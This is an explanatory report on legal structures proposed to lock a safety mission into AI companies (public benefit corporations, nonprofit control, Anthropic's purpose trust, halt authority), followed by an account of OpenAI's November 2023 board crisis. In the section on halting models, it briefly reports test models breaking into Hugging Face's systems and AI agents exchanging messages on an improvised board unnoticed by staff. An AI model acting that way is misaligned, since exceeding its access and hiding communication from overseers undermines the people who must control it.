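# Governance structures proposed to lock a safety mission into an AI company

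## What is a mission lock, and what legal parts is it built from?

A mission lock is a legal arrangement meant to keep a company to a stated purpose even when its owners or managers would prefer otherwise. Mission locks have become important in AI because some leading developers set out to make the technology safe and then had to raise enormous sums to build it. Their founders and critics have mainly proposed independent trustees or directors who can halt a model, company rules that are hard to amend, and limits on what investors can earn.

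Most of the evidence comes from two companies. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. Since October 2025 the business has operated as OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints its directors and can remove them.

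Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects most of its directors. Anthropic (2026) announced that its initial public offering closed on 20 November 2026.

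### Investors, leaders and competitors

A company that wants to influence how AI develops needs capital, staff and customers. When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it argued that useful safety research depends on building the most advanced models, and that commercial success pays for much of that work. OpenAI said it restructured in 2025 because it needed to raise capital and to attract and keep talent. Anthropic raised $65 billion in one funding round in May 2026. People who supply money or labour on that scale gain influence over what the company does next, and customers can take their business to a rival.

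Investors usually want the highest return, and company law gives them ways to press for it. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by the Twitter directors' advisers that, in Gadinis's view, the directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum.

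Pressure can also come from a company's own leaders, who may want growth or control for themselves and who decide much of what the board hears. Fortune (2026) reported that former members of OpenAI's board had testified about being misled by the chief executive, Sam Altman. A misled board may not know when to use its powers, even if it has all the formal powers it needs.

Competition can pull a company away from its mission even if nobody inside it wants that. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, asked in the same ABC News article whether OpenAI and Anthropic would loosen their models' safeguards once Chinese competitors offered models that answer almost anything. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found a related pressure in Anthropic's filing for its share sale. The company expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to carry out AI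 research. Company documents can restrain investors and executives, who act through their votes and positions in the company, but they cannot restrain competitors.

### Who controls a Delaware company

Both companies are Delaware corporations, whose founding document is the certificate of incorporation. It sets a company's purpose, share classes and voting rules. Lawyers often call this document the charter, but the OpenAI Charter is a separate statement of principles that OpenAI published in 2018.

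Shareholders choose the directors. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders* and the sections after it, they vote every year, each share carries one vote, and the candidates with the most votes win, unless the company's own documents provide otherwise. The directors then run the company or supervise those who do, according to the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, and in practice they appoint the chief executive. Holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove a director at any time without giving a reason. (A board whose members serve staggered terms has more protection.)

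Directors also owe the corporation and its shareholders fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act for someone else's benefit. The state's guide, *The Delaware Way*, names two. The duty of loyalty forbids directors to put their own interests first, and the duty of care requires them to inform themselves before deciding. Courts rarely second-guess directors who have met these duties, a practice known as the business judgment rule.

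An ordinary board already has a good deal of freedom. It could delay an AI model for six months on the ground that a disaster would ruin the company, and a court would probably not overturn the decision. But shareholders could punish the board for it. As Anthropic pointed out, only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and companies often pay directors in shares as well. Customers and the public have no comparable way to hold a board to account.

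### Separating votes from money

A company can change who holds those powers by issuing different kinds of shares. The Delaware Code's *§ 151. Classes and series of stock; redemption; rights* lets a certificate of incorporation create classes with full votes, limited votes or none. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 151* cites Facebook and Google, whose founders received shares with ten votes each while the public received shares with one vote or none.

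A certificate can go further and give one class the right to elect particular directors. In that case only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause, and the other shareholders cannot vote them out, however many shares they own. This rule makes it possible to hand control of a board to people who own almost nothing of the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before listing, describes five classes:

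| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mostly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| F | A company that the co-founders own | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
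| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

OpenAI similarly used a nonprofit to separate control from share ownership. When its 2025 restructuring closed, the OpenAI Foundation held 26% of the shares in OpenAI Group PBC, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%, but special voting rights let the foundation appoint the whole board.

Separating voting rights from financial interests weakens investors' control over directors. But it does not by itself make the new vote holders care about safety, or give anyone a remedy if they do not. For those purposes, OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on three legal forms, which they combine in different ways.

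### The public benefit corporation

Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company that must name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. Its directors must balance that benefit, the financial interests of shareholders, and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both PBCs.

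PBC status permits directors to favour the mission but does not force them to. The statute requires them to balance the three interests, but it attaches no weights to them and protects almost any honest attempt at weighing them. A director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company does not on its own count as a conflict of interest. A board that studies the risks of a new model would therefore satisfy the duty whether it held the model back at great cost or released it because a rival was about to ship.

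A 2026 paper on OpenAI, whose abstract appeared on LexBlog, argues that Delaware designed the public benefit corporation for ordinary businesses that wanted to add a social aim, and that its protections were meant for directors who gave up some profit. In a company that started with a mission, the paper concludes, the same protections cover directors who give up some of the mission.

Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of a PBC's outstanding shares can sue its board for failing to balance competing interests as the statute requires. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Members of the public have no claim under the statute, even if the company harms them.

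The listing greatly reduced the stake a shareholder needs to sue on Anthropic's behalf. At the $965 billion valuation of May 2026, 2% of the company was worth about $19 billion, so in effect only its largest backers could have sued. At the $83 a share that Anthropic (2026) set for the public sale, 24,097 shares are enough, and a wealthy critic could quickly buy that many for about $2 million. The usual conditions for suing on a company's behalf still apply, including that the shareholder already held shares when the disputed decision took place. The plaintiff would then have to overcome the protection for informed and disinterested decisions.

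The Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's company disputes, showed how strong that protection is in July 2026. *Drakes Landing* concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. MPower ran short of cash in early 2025, and two of its largest lenders took control through a rescue financing that left existing shareholders with a much smaller stake. Some of those shareholders sued. An ordinary company's board must seek the best price for shareholders when it sells control. The court held that a PBC's directors need not do this and must instead balance shareholders' interests with the company's public benefit and the interests of others it affects, as Wachtell Lipton (2026) reported. The court dismissed every claim. According to Reed Smith's *Decision of First Impression*, the judge suggested that stricter review might apply to PBC boards in such sales but did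 not define it.

This helps against the kind of bid that Gadinis described, because a PBC's directors can turn down a rich buyer they think is dangerous. The case is much less useful to a plaintiff who believes a board has neglected its mission, because the directors would have the same protection against that claim. The shareholders in *Drakes Landing* complained only about money, as Meredith Ervine noted on the DealLawyers blog, so the court had no reason to consider how much attention a board owes to its public benefit. There is little other case law, although Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen PBCs that are publicly listed or plan to be.

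Some lawyers doubt that the PBC form adds much. Weiss (2026) argues in the *Arizona State Law Journal* that ordinary corporate law already supplies many of the advantages claimed for special business forms, such as freedom for managers to put the public interest first. *Drakes Landing* gives this view some support, since the court also suggested that the claims would have failed even if MPower had been a conventional company, under a newer Delaware rule that protects properly approved transactions. The clearest remaining difference is that a PBC's board can refuse to sell to the highest bidder without having to argue that the refusal benefits shareholders.

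A PBC must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The board chooses the objectives and the measures of success. The company need not publish the report or have an outsider check it unless its own rules require that. Shareholders can also vote to give up PBC status.

### Control by a nonprofit

A nonprofit has no owners who expect a return. The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* quotes OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation, under which the organisation does not exist for anyone's private gain and its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its purpose. A nonprofit's directors must use its assets for its purpose, though they may still run a business through it. OpenAI's nonprofit governed its for-profit subsidiary directly from 2019, and since October 2025 it has appointed the separate board of OpenAI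 Group PBC.

Charitable status constrains directors more than PBC status does. A PBC's directors may weigh the mission against profit and choose profit, whereas a charity's directors may pursue profit only as a means to the charity's ends, though they have wide discretion over which means to use.

It also has public enforcers, the state attorneys general who supervise charities. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose*, written before the restructuring closed, explained that the attorneys general of Delaware and California could sue OpenAI's nonprofit to make it run the business in line with its mission. They could do this because the nonprofit directly controlled the business. The article warned that if the nonprofit lost that control, the attorneys general might be left giving it orders it could not carry out.

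How well the form protects the mission therefore depends on the nonprofit's powers over the company beneath it. *November Update*, from the Not For Private Gain campaign against OpenAI's first restructuring plan, describes the powers the nonprofit kept in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation has the sole right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and can halt the release of a model. It can also remove directors, but it shares that right with others. Under Delaware law, a nonprofit without shareholders cannot merge with a PBC, which rules out one simple way of ending such an arrangement.

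Someone who thinks a charity has betrayed its purpose can complain to the attorney general but usually cannot sue the charity themselves. The attorney general is an elected or appointed official with many other duties, and decides alone whether to act.

### The purpose trust

In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for the benefit of particular people, who can go to court if the trustees misuse it. In a purpose trust, trustees hold property to achieve a stated aim, and there are no such beneficiaries to go to court. Under Delaware's statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, the aim need not be charitable.

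Lawyers outside AI have used purpose trusts to keep businesses independent after their founders leave. These trusts are attractive, according to the Oregon State Bar (2025), because decision-makers do not gain directly from higher profits and so can think about the company's long-term health and its workers. Anthropic adopted a purpose trust for the same reason. Its Trust holds the Class T share, and the trustees have no financial interest in how the company performs.

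Because the trust has no beneficiaries, someone else has to hold the trustees to its purpose. Delaware law gives this job to an "enforcer", whom the trust document names or, if it names no one, the Court of Chancery appoints. A person with a particular interest in the purpose, not just one shared with the general public, can ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer. The trust document can also give one person or group the exclusive right to sue. Unlike charity law, the statute gives the attorney general no role.

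In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped draft the arrangement, write that the company and groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough can enforce the Trust. These are the parties whose influence the Trust exists to offset. They have much more reason to sue trustees for neglecting profit than for neglecting safety.

The trustees' duty is also less strict than the name "purpose trust" might suggest. The Trust has the same purpose as Anthropic, so its trustees must see that the company responsibly balances its shareholders' returns, the interests of the people it affects and its public benefit. Anthropic's directors already have a similar duty because the company is a PBC. The trust form adds a group of people who do this balancing without owning any of the profits.

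The trustees' power over Anthropic's board comes from the Class T share, since trust law gives them no authority over a company. The certificate of incorporation sets the rights of that share, and the company can amend the certificate.

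## What features have founders and critics said a lasting lock needs?

A company can be a PBC, answer to a nonprofit or let a trust choose most of its directors, and still abandon its mission. Founders, campaigners and legal scholars have therefore proposed further features, eight of which recur. These concern who the overseers are, what they can do and find out, and how hard it is to remove their powers.

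OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told Congress in May 2023 that the company's unusual structure kept it focused on its mission. He listed the nonprofit's control of the business, the directors' duty to the mission, a board majority that held no shares, a limit on profits, and the nonprofit's right to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI). Not For Private Gain (2025) quoted this testimony in an open letter when OpenAI was planning a restructuring that the campaign expected would remove most of these safeguards.

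### Amoral drift

Much of the case for these features rests on a theory of how companies lose a social purpose. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales called this process "amoral drift" in 2017. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, applies the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic.

In Hart and Zingales's model, a bidder offers a high price for a listed company because it plans to drop the company's costly good behaviour. Each shareholder owns too few shares to decide the outcome, so none feels responsible, and even those who would prefer the good behaviour to continue sell their shares. Directors foresee this and drop the good behaviour themselves, which raises the share price and keeps bidders away. Many directors also believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law obliges them to maximise profit.

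The proposed remedies take power away from shareholders, for example through unequal voting rights or a board like a charitable foundation's. These protect against takeovers, but *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that AI companies have guarded against the wrong people. The companies pay scarce researchers and suppliers of computing power partly in shares. The chapter calls these people and firms "superstakeholders" because they want profits as much as any investor does and can also cripple the company by leaving.

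The chapter's main evidence is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. The board dismissed Altman, employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and within days the board took him back. The dismissal had put planned sales of employees' shares in doubt. When a sale went ahead in February 2024, it valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power, and Altman had told an interviewer that losing Microsoft's servers would paralyse OpenAI's work.

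This is a plausible account of why the board lost so quickly, but it is weak evidence for the chapter's suggestion that drift may be inevitable. The chapter says it can only speculate about what happened. Shares gave the staff a motive to bring Altman back, but loyalty to him or surprise at his abrupt dismissal might also have motivated them. The staff had power because they were hard to replace, and that would have been true even if they had been paid only a salary. It is also unclear how far the dispute was about safety. Stokel-Walker (2026) noted in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust, but Fried and Reiter (2026) think safety was apparently part of the reason, as they write in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*.

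The word "drift" is also a problem because it assumes that a company was committed to its mission to begin with. According to the chapter, there is no easy answer to whether OpenAI's founders ever were. Competition could also push a company away from its mission. The argument is most convincing as a warning that taking votes from shareholders does nothing about staff and suppliers, who may want the same things as shareholders do and can do damage much faster.

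### Choosing overseers and directors

OpenAI's 2019 structure allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold stakes in the for-profit business, and barred those who did from voting where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Anthropic later required all its trustees to be financially disinterested, which gives investors fewer ways to tempt them.

Removing overseers' reasons to favour profit does not give them a reason to work hard for the mission. Fried and Reiter call such overseers "agents without principals". A company cannot easily reward them for protecting humanity, because nobody can measure how well they have done it. Critics usually say they will do too little when founders, investors and staff all oppose them, and Fried and Reiter add that they may also do too much.

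Directors can also have an indirect financial interest in the company. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) raised concerns about directors whom OpenAI considered independent although they had dealings with it through other organisations. When a nonprofit owns shares in the company, a rise in the share price gives its directors more to spend on causes they favour, even if they own no shares themselves.

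Overseers also need some power over the people who run the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the Trust as "a different kind of stockholder". Anthropic wanted most of its directors to answer to the trustees as ordinary directors answer to shareholders. It expected the trustees to stay out of everyday business and deal mainly with extreme events, for example by making sure that the company's leaders had an incentive to check future models for catastrophic risks rather than rush them to market.

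The power to choose directors has a legal limit, which Not For Private Gain (2025) explained to the attorneys general in May 2025. A PBC's directors have the same duty to balance profit and mission whether a nonprofit or investors appoint them. If the nonprofit dismisses directors for choosing profit, their replacements face the same facts and duty, and may make the same choice. The campaign therefore wanted OpenAI's certificate of incorporation to require directors to put the mission first. It also wanted the nonprofit to be able to dismiss executives as well as directors.

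The power is even less effective if the same people sit on both boards, because they would have to judge their own decisions and, in a serious case, remove themselves.

### Halting a model and knowing when to

Halt authority lets overseers stop or delay a model without replacing anyone. The attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted on a form of it when they allowed OpenAI to restructure in 2025. Not For Private Gain considered the nonprofit's right to approve safety decisions the most important improvement on the company's first plan. Halt authority is useful when a launch date or a rival's announcement creates pressure to release a model before a board can be changed. Under OpenAI's agreement, a committee can hold back a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds.

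Authority over public releases alone may be too narrow. It could not have prevented an incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which models it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Overseers may also never use their right to intervene, or they may halt a project and its engineers may take it to another company. In a 2023 article, the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita raised the more basic problem that the authority to switch off an AI system may be worthless if the company has lost control of it.

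Overseers also need a way to learn that something is wrong. Anthropic's trustees have a contractual right to request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their purpose, according to Morley and colleagues. The company can refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding clearly unreasonable expense.

A right to request information is most useful to people who know what to request. Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's safety committee consists of part-time board members and called for details of its staff, funding and access to the company's technology. It also asked whether the nonprofit's board had its own lawyers, since the company's lawyers work for the company. Even well-supported overseers may not hear about a problem if management misses the warning signs. In May 2026, some OpenAI staff noticed that AI agents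 were exchanging messages on an improvised message board but did not understand how serious this was.

A hypothetical case shows why the power to appoint directors, the authority to halt a release and access to information serve different purposes. A public benefit corporation has finished a model and plans to release it in ten days. A $20 billion funding round closes in three weeks, and the investors expect the model to be on sale by then. Testers tell the board that the model reliably helps with making a biological weapon. The directors weigh the danger against the money and vote to go ahead with extra monitoring, but a separate group of overseers disagrees.

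If the overseers can only appoint and remove directors, they have to find replacements willing to join during a crisis. The new directors then have to understand the test results, reverse the vote and make the chief executive comply, and by then the model may be on sale. They would also have to weigh the lost funding, and might lawfully reach the same decision as their predecessors. Replacing most of the board would probably alarm the investors more than a delay would.

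Overseers with halt authority can stop a release immediately. But the directors who wanted it remain in place and can propose a slightly altered model a week later. The overseers would have to keep refusing as a funding deadline approached. They would need different directors to change what the company proposes.

Neither power helps if the board doesn't pass the testers' warning on to the overseers. The overseers might see only a summary in which executives describe the risk as manageable. Technical staff of their own could examine the test results, and a lawyer of their own could tell them whether investors might sue over a halt. But overseers with information and no other power could do little except object or resign.

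### Making the lock hard to undo

The investors in this case might refuse to pay until the company abolished the overseers' halt authority. Entrenched provisions can be changed only by more than an ordinary majority or with the consent of a particular body, which makes such a demand harder to meet. Not For Private Gain asked for the OpenAI nonprofit's powers to be "protected from amendment or dilution". Dilution would weaken the powers without changing their wording, for instance by issuing new voting shares.

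Whether a promise legally binds a company can depend on which document contains it. The OpenAI Charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. The attorneys general made OpenAI Group PBC adopt the Charter as its principles in 2025. But Not For Private Gain noted that this commitment would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which does not include it.

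A lock can also be too rigid. Anthropic wanted the Trust to withstand attempts to get around it, but thought a new arrangement of this kind was unlikely to be right the first time, so it let a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Fried and Reiter call this power a "kill switch" and support it as a restraint on reckless trustees, though they accept that it also makes timid trustees more likely. The post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that shareholders might never need to use it, because the threat alone could keep trustees from acting against shareholders' interests.

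*Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose* (Tallarita, 2024) suggests that a contract could forbid a company to sell its technology to a for-profit firm or to give executives stock options. But a contract could not specify whom to hire as chief executive or when to dismiss them, and a company with too many fixed rules could not compete. This is a good reason to entrench the overseers' powers and leave most individual decisions to their judgement.

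Limits on profit reduce what investors stand to gain from breaking the lock. OpenAI's 2019 profit cap let investors and employees earn returns up to a ceiling, with anything above it belonging to the nonprofit. Altman said in 2020 that a successful AGI developer might capture so much of the future's wealth that no one group of investors should have it. But investors still want growth just as much until they reach the ceiling, so a high cap affects only extraordinary success.

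Investors can also make new funding conditional on removing a cap, and Not For Private Gain cited reports that some of OpenAI's investors had done so. According to Gatti, Tallarita's 2023 article predicts this kind of pressure, since a company that completely ruled out pursuing profit would struggle to raise money against rivals that left the question open.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers other ways to change the incentives. A company could give employees more shares if it met safety goals over about three years. But safety is hard to measure, the board measuring it might itself have drifted from the mission, and some dangers may appear much later than three years. The company could also borrow on terms that penalize it for abandoning its mission, and use the cash to pay staff who would otherwise demand shares. One proposed type of bond needs no repayment if the company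 meets its social goals. Another type of debt turns into shares if the founders give up the mission, which would reduce everyone else's stake. According to the chapter, too few lenders would probably accept such terms.

### Enforcement and publication

Overseers may neglect the mission even if investors have no power over them. Tallarita argued that "insulation is not enough" and that outsiders need both the legal power to enforce a company's purpose and a strong incentive to use that power. In 2025, Not For Private Gain proposed that if OpenAI would not give its nonprofit enough control, its certificate of incorporation should create another enforcement system at least as independent and robust as supervision by the attorneys general. Delaware law allows a certificate to include almost any rule about running the company that does not conflict with state law.

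The hard part is finding a suitable enforcer. Tallarita thought attorneys general were too busy and short-staffed to police nonprofits closely. Elon Musk, who helped fund OpenAI at the start and now owns a competitor, had the motivation when he sued it in 2024, but Tallarita doubted that the "founding agreement" he relied on was a real contract. Its promise to develop AGI for the public benefit "when applicable" also seemed to let the board decide when the promise applied. Tallarita conceded that it might be impossible to design a system with both a determined enforcer and a clear duty to enforce.

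Tallarita wanted AI companies to publish what listed companies do, including their certificates, bylaws and major contracts, because Musk had little public information about how OpenAI worked and had to guess the rest. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* called on Anthropic to publish the agreement that governs the Trust, or at least to let an auditor read it and report on it. The post took the company's refusal as a sign that the terms were weak, although companies also keep agreements private for ordinary commercial reasons. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI for the board resolution that defines its safety committee's authority.

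Publishing one document may not be enough if it depends on another that stays private. Fried and Reiter found an example in Anthropic's pre-listing certificate. Certain board decisions could require either the consent of a particular director, apparently chosen by investors, or at least 61% of the board's votes. The Trust's four directors out of seven fell just short of that. The list of those decisions was in a confidential agreement, so outsiders could not tell how much power the Trust's majority had.

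Even a complete set of documents would show only what overseers are allowed to do. The tests below therefore cover the rules separately from what overseers have done, and apply to both companies.

| Feature | What do the rules allow? | What has happened? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overseers with no financial stake | Do the rules bar overseers from owning shares or having business ties to the company? | Have overseers stayed free of such interests? |
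| Power over directors | Can overseers appoint and remove most of the board? | Have they ever done so against management's wishes? |
| Halt authority | Can overseers stop training, internal use and release without the board's agreement? | Have they stopped or delayed a model? |
| Information, staff and counsel | Do overseers have access to company records, and their own staff and lawyers? | Have they learned of dangers in time to act? |
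| Entrenched provisions | Who can change the lock, and do they need the overseers' consent? | Has anyone weakened or bypassed it? |
| Limits on profit | Is there a ceiling on returns, and who receives the excess? | Has the ceiling survived new fundraising? |
| Outside enforcement | Can someone with a reason to defend the mission go to court? | Has an enforcer intervened, and did anything change? |
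| Publication | Can the public read every document that defines the lock? | Has the company disclosed how overseers used their powers? |

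## Why did OpenAI's nonprofit board lose the fight of November 2023?

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. By the following Tuesday it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board. The directors had acted within their legal powers, and nobody had the right to overrule them. They reversed their decision because the staff, computing power and money that OpenAI depended on could all go elsewhere.

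### A charity in charge of a business

When OpenAI's founders set up the nonprofit in 2015, they knew the work would be expensive and expected to pay for it with donations, according to a letter that OpenAI (2025) sent to California's attorney general. By 2019 OpenAI thought it needed billions of dollars for computers and staff, so it created OpenAI LP, a for-profit company controlled by the nonprofit's board, with a cap on investors' returns. OpenAI (2019) announced that the company's first duty would be to the OpenAI Charter. All investors and employees signed agreements accepting that this duty came before their returns, even if they lost their whole stake, and the paperwork began with a warning about this in a large purple box. OpenAI's website later advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*.

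These terms gave investors little ground for complaint if the board chose the mission over money. But OpenAI still needed their money, and needed more as it grew. In 2019 the company had about 100 employees and planned to develop new technology, not commercial products. By November 2023 it had 770 employees and ChatGPT, one of the best-known products in the world. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and became OpenAI's only supplier of computing power, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023.

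The board had six members when the crisis began. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever were co-founders who worked at the company. The other three were outsiders who held no shares: Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. According to *Non-profit motives*, an article written just after the crisis, the bylaws let a majority of directors appoint or remove board members, and the board answered only to itself.

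The outsiders made up only half of the board, so they needed an insider's vote to remove Altman, and Sutskever gave them one. In sworn testimony from October 2025, published on LessWrong as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year. The board had always had the power to dismiss its chief executive, but Sutskever said removing Altman had not been feasible until several directors left and most of those remaining were not obviously Altman's friends.

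### What the directors knew

Sutskever gave his deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. The trial in spring 2026 produced further sworn accounts of the dismissal. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that she had thought OpenAI's structure could resist pressure from investors. But the structure also relied on the company's leaders to keep the board informed, and she came to doubt that the directors could trust what Altman told them.

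According to trial coverage by Robertson and Lopatto (2026), Toner said, for example, that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little about what the company was doing. On that account, the board had no chance to consider delaying the company's most important product.

In a 52-page memo, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of turning executives against one another. He sent it only to the three outside directors, by disappearing email. Sutskever said Altman would have found a way to stop the discussions if he had known about them. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that he and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, had also discussed removing Altman.

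Murati supplied most of the screenshots in the memo, and Sutskever had not checked her accounts himself. He suggested in the memo that the directors might talk to several other employees, but he could not recall discussing this with them. One allegation concerned the safety review of the GPT-4 Turbo model, and Sutskever admitted he did not know whether the review had taken place. He said the experience had taught him the importance of first-hand knowledge.

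Murati also testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, and that he had at times deceived her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman disagreed with the accounts of Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley when Musk's lawyer put them to him, The Mendocino Voice reported. California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* quotes him as regretting "misunderstandings" but denying that he had tried to deceive the board.

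The four witnesses make a serious case, but their accounts were not independent. Much of Sutskever's evidence came from Murati, and Toner testified that Sutskever's and Murati's concerns had strengthened the board's own (The Verge, 2026). The directors had good reason to investigate, but a much weaker basis for persuading 770 employees, most of whom had heard none of this, that Altman had to leave immediately.

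### Five days in November

The board announced its decision on the Friday in a statement on OpenAI's website. It wrote that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors and that this had hindered their work, but it gave no examples (OpenAI, 2023). The board made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. It expected Brockman to stay at the company, but he resigned in protest. Altman testified that he had told the directors that announcing the news in a blog post would cause chaos, and that they had replied that it was too late to stop (Lopatto, 2026).

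On Saturday it became public that employees could lose a chance to sell their shares. The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The deal had been due to close as soon as the following month, but it was now in doubt, according to The Star's *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023).

That weekend the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever did not know which side had proposed it. He opposed the idea, and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive. Lopatto reported that Toner testified it was "an option worth considering". The idea had some basis in OpenAI's commitments, since the company had said in 2019 that it would merge with an organisation that shared its values to avoid a race, even if investors received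 nothing. The merger would also have given the board leaders who had run an AI laboratory. The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles, though Sutskever could not say what they were.

Altman returned to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate. Murati, whom the board had chosen to replace him, was by then trying to rehire him, according to Fortune (2023). The directors refused to bring him back and replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Microsoft then promised jobs at a new AI research subsidiary to Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employees who wanted to join them.

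By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated Altman, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever signed it after apologising publicly for his part in the dismissal. Investors were looking into legal action, Salesforce had offered to match researchers' salaries, and some of OpenAI's customers were approaching its competitors Anthropic and Cohere.

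The employees justified their demand by criticising the board's conduct, not by defending their shares. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* reproduces passages in which they called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and said the directors lacked care for its mission. They also complained that the board had replaced Murati within two days of appointing her. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), they alleged that the board had said destroying OpenAI would be consistent with its mission.

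The two sides reached an agreement late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive, but neither he nor Brockman immediately regained a seat on the board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director. Microsoft received the right to send a non-voting observer. In OpenAI's announcement, Altman told staff that the company had lost no employees or customers. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the share sale was back on track.

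### Why legal control was not enough

The directors agreed to leave, though no court or shareholder vote had reversed their decision to fire Sam Altman. On Monday, they had still seemed willing to see how many employees would actually resign.

A board can usually dismiss a chief executive because the employees stay, but most of OpenAI's employees were prepared to leave with theirs. The nonprofit controlled the legal entity, including its contracts and name, but could not make employees stay or investors provide more capital. If it had lost both, it would have kept full authority over a company without most of its staff or further investment.

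Microsoft's offer to hire everyone at OpenAI made leaving much easier. Instead of finding jobs separately, possibly at competing firms, employees could move as a group to a company that already owned the computers they used. Each new signature also reduced the risk for the next person to sign, because a team that moved together would lose less of its work. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had not demanded Altman's return and had been trying to stabilise OpenAI, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). That may well be true, but the public offer strengthened the employees' position whatever his motive.

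The directors could have won only if they had been ready to lose most of the company. Sutskever confirmed that when executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission, Toner replied that it would be consistent. Her reading of the mission is defensible, since closing the company could in some situations do more for humanity than keeping it open. Sutskever said he could imagine such a situation, but he was certain that November 2023 was not one.

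The board also had no means of stopping the work. It could break up OpenAI, but the employees would have continued developing AI at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board would have had authority over them. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she had signed the letter because she expected Microsoft to be less committed to safety.

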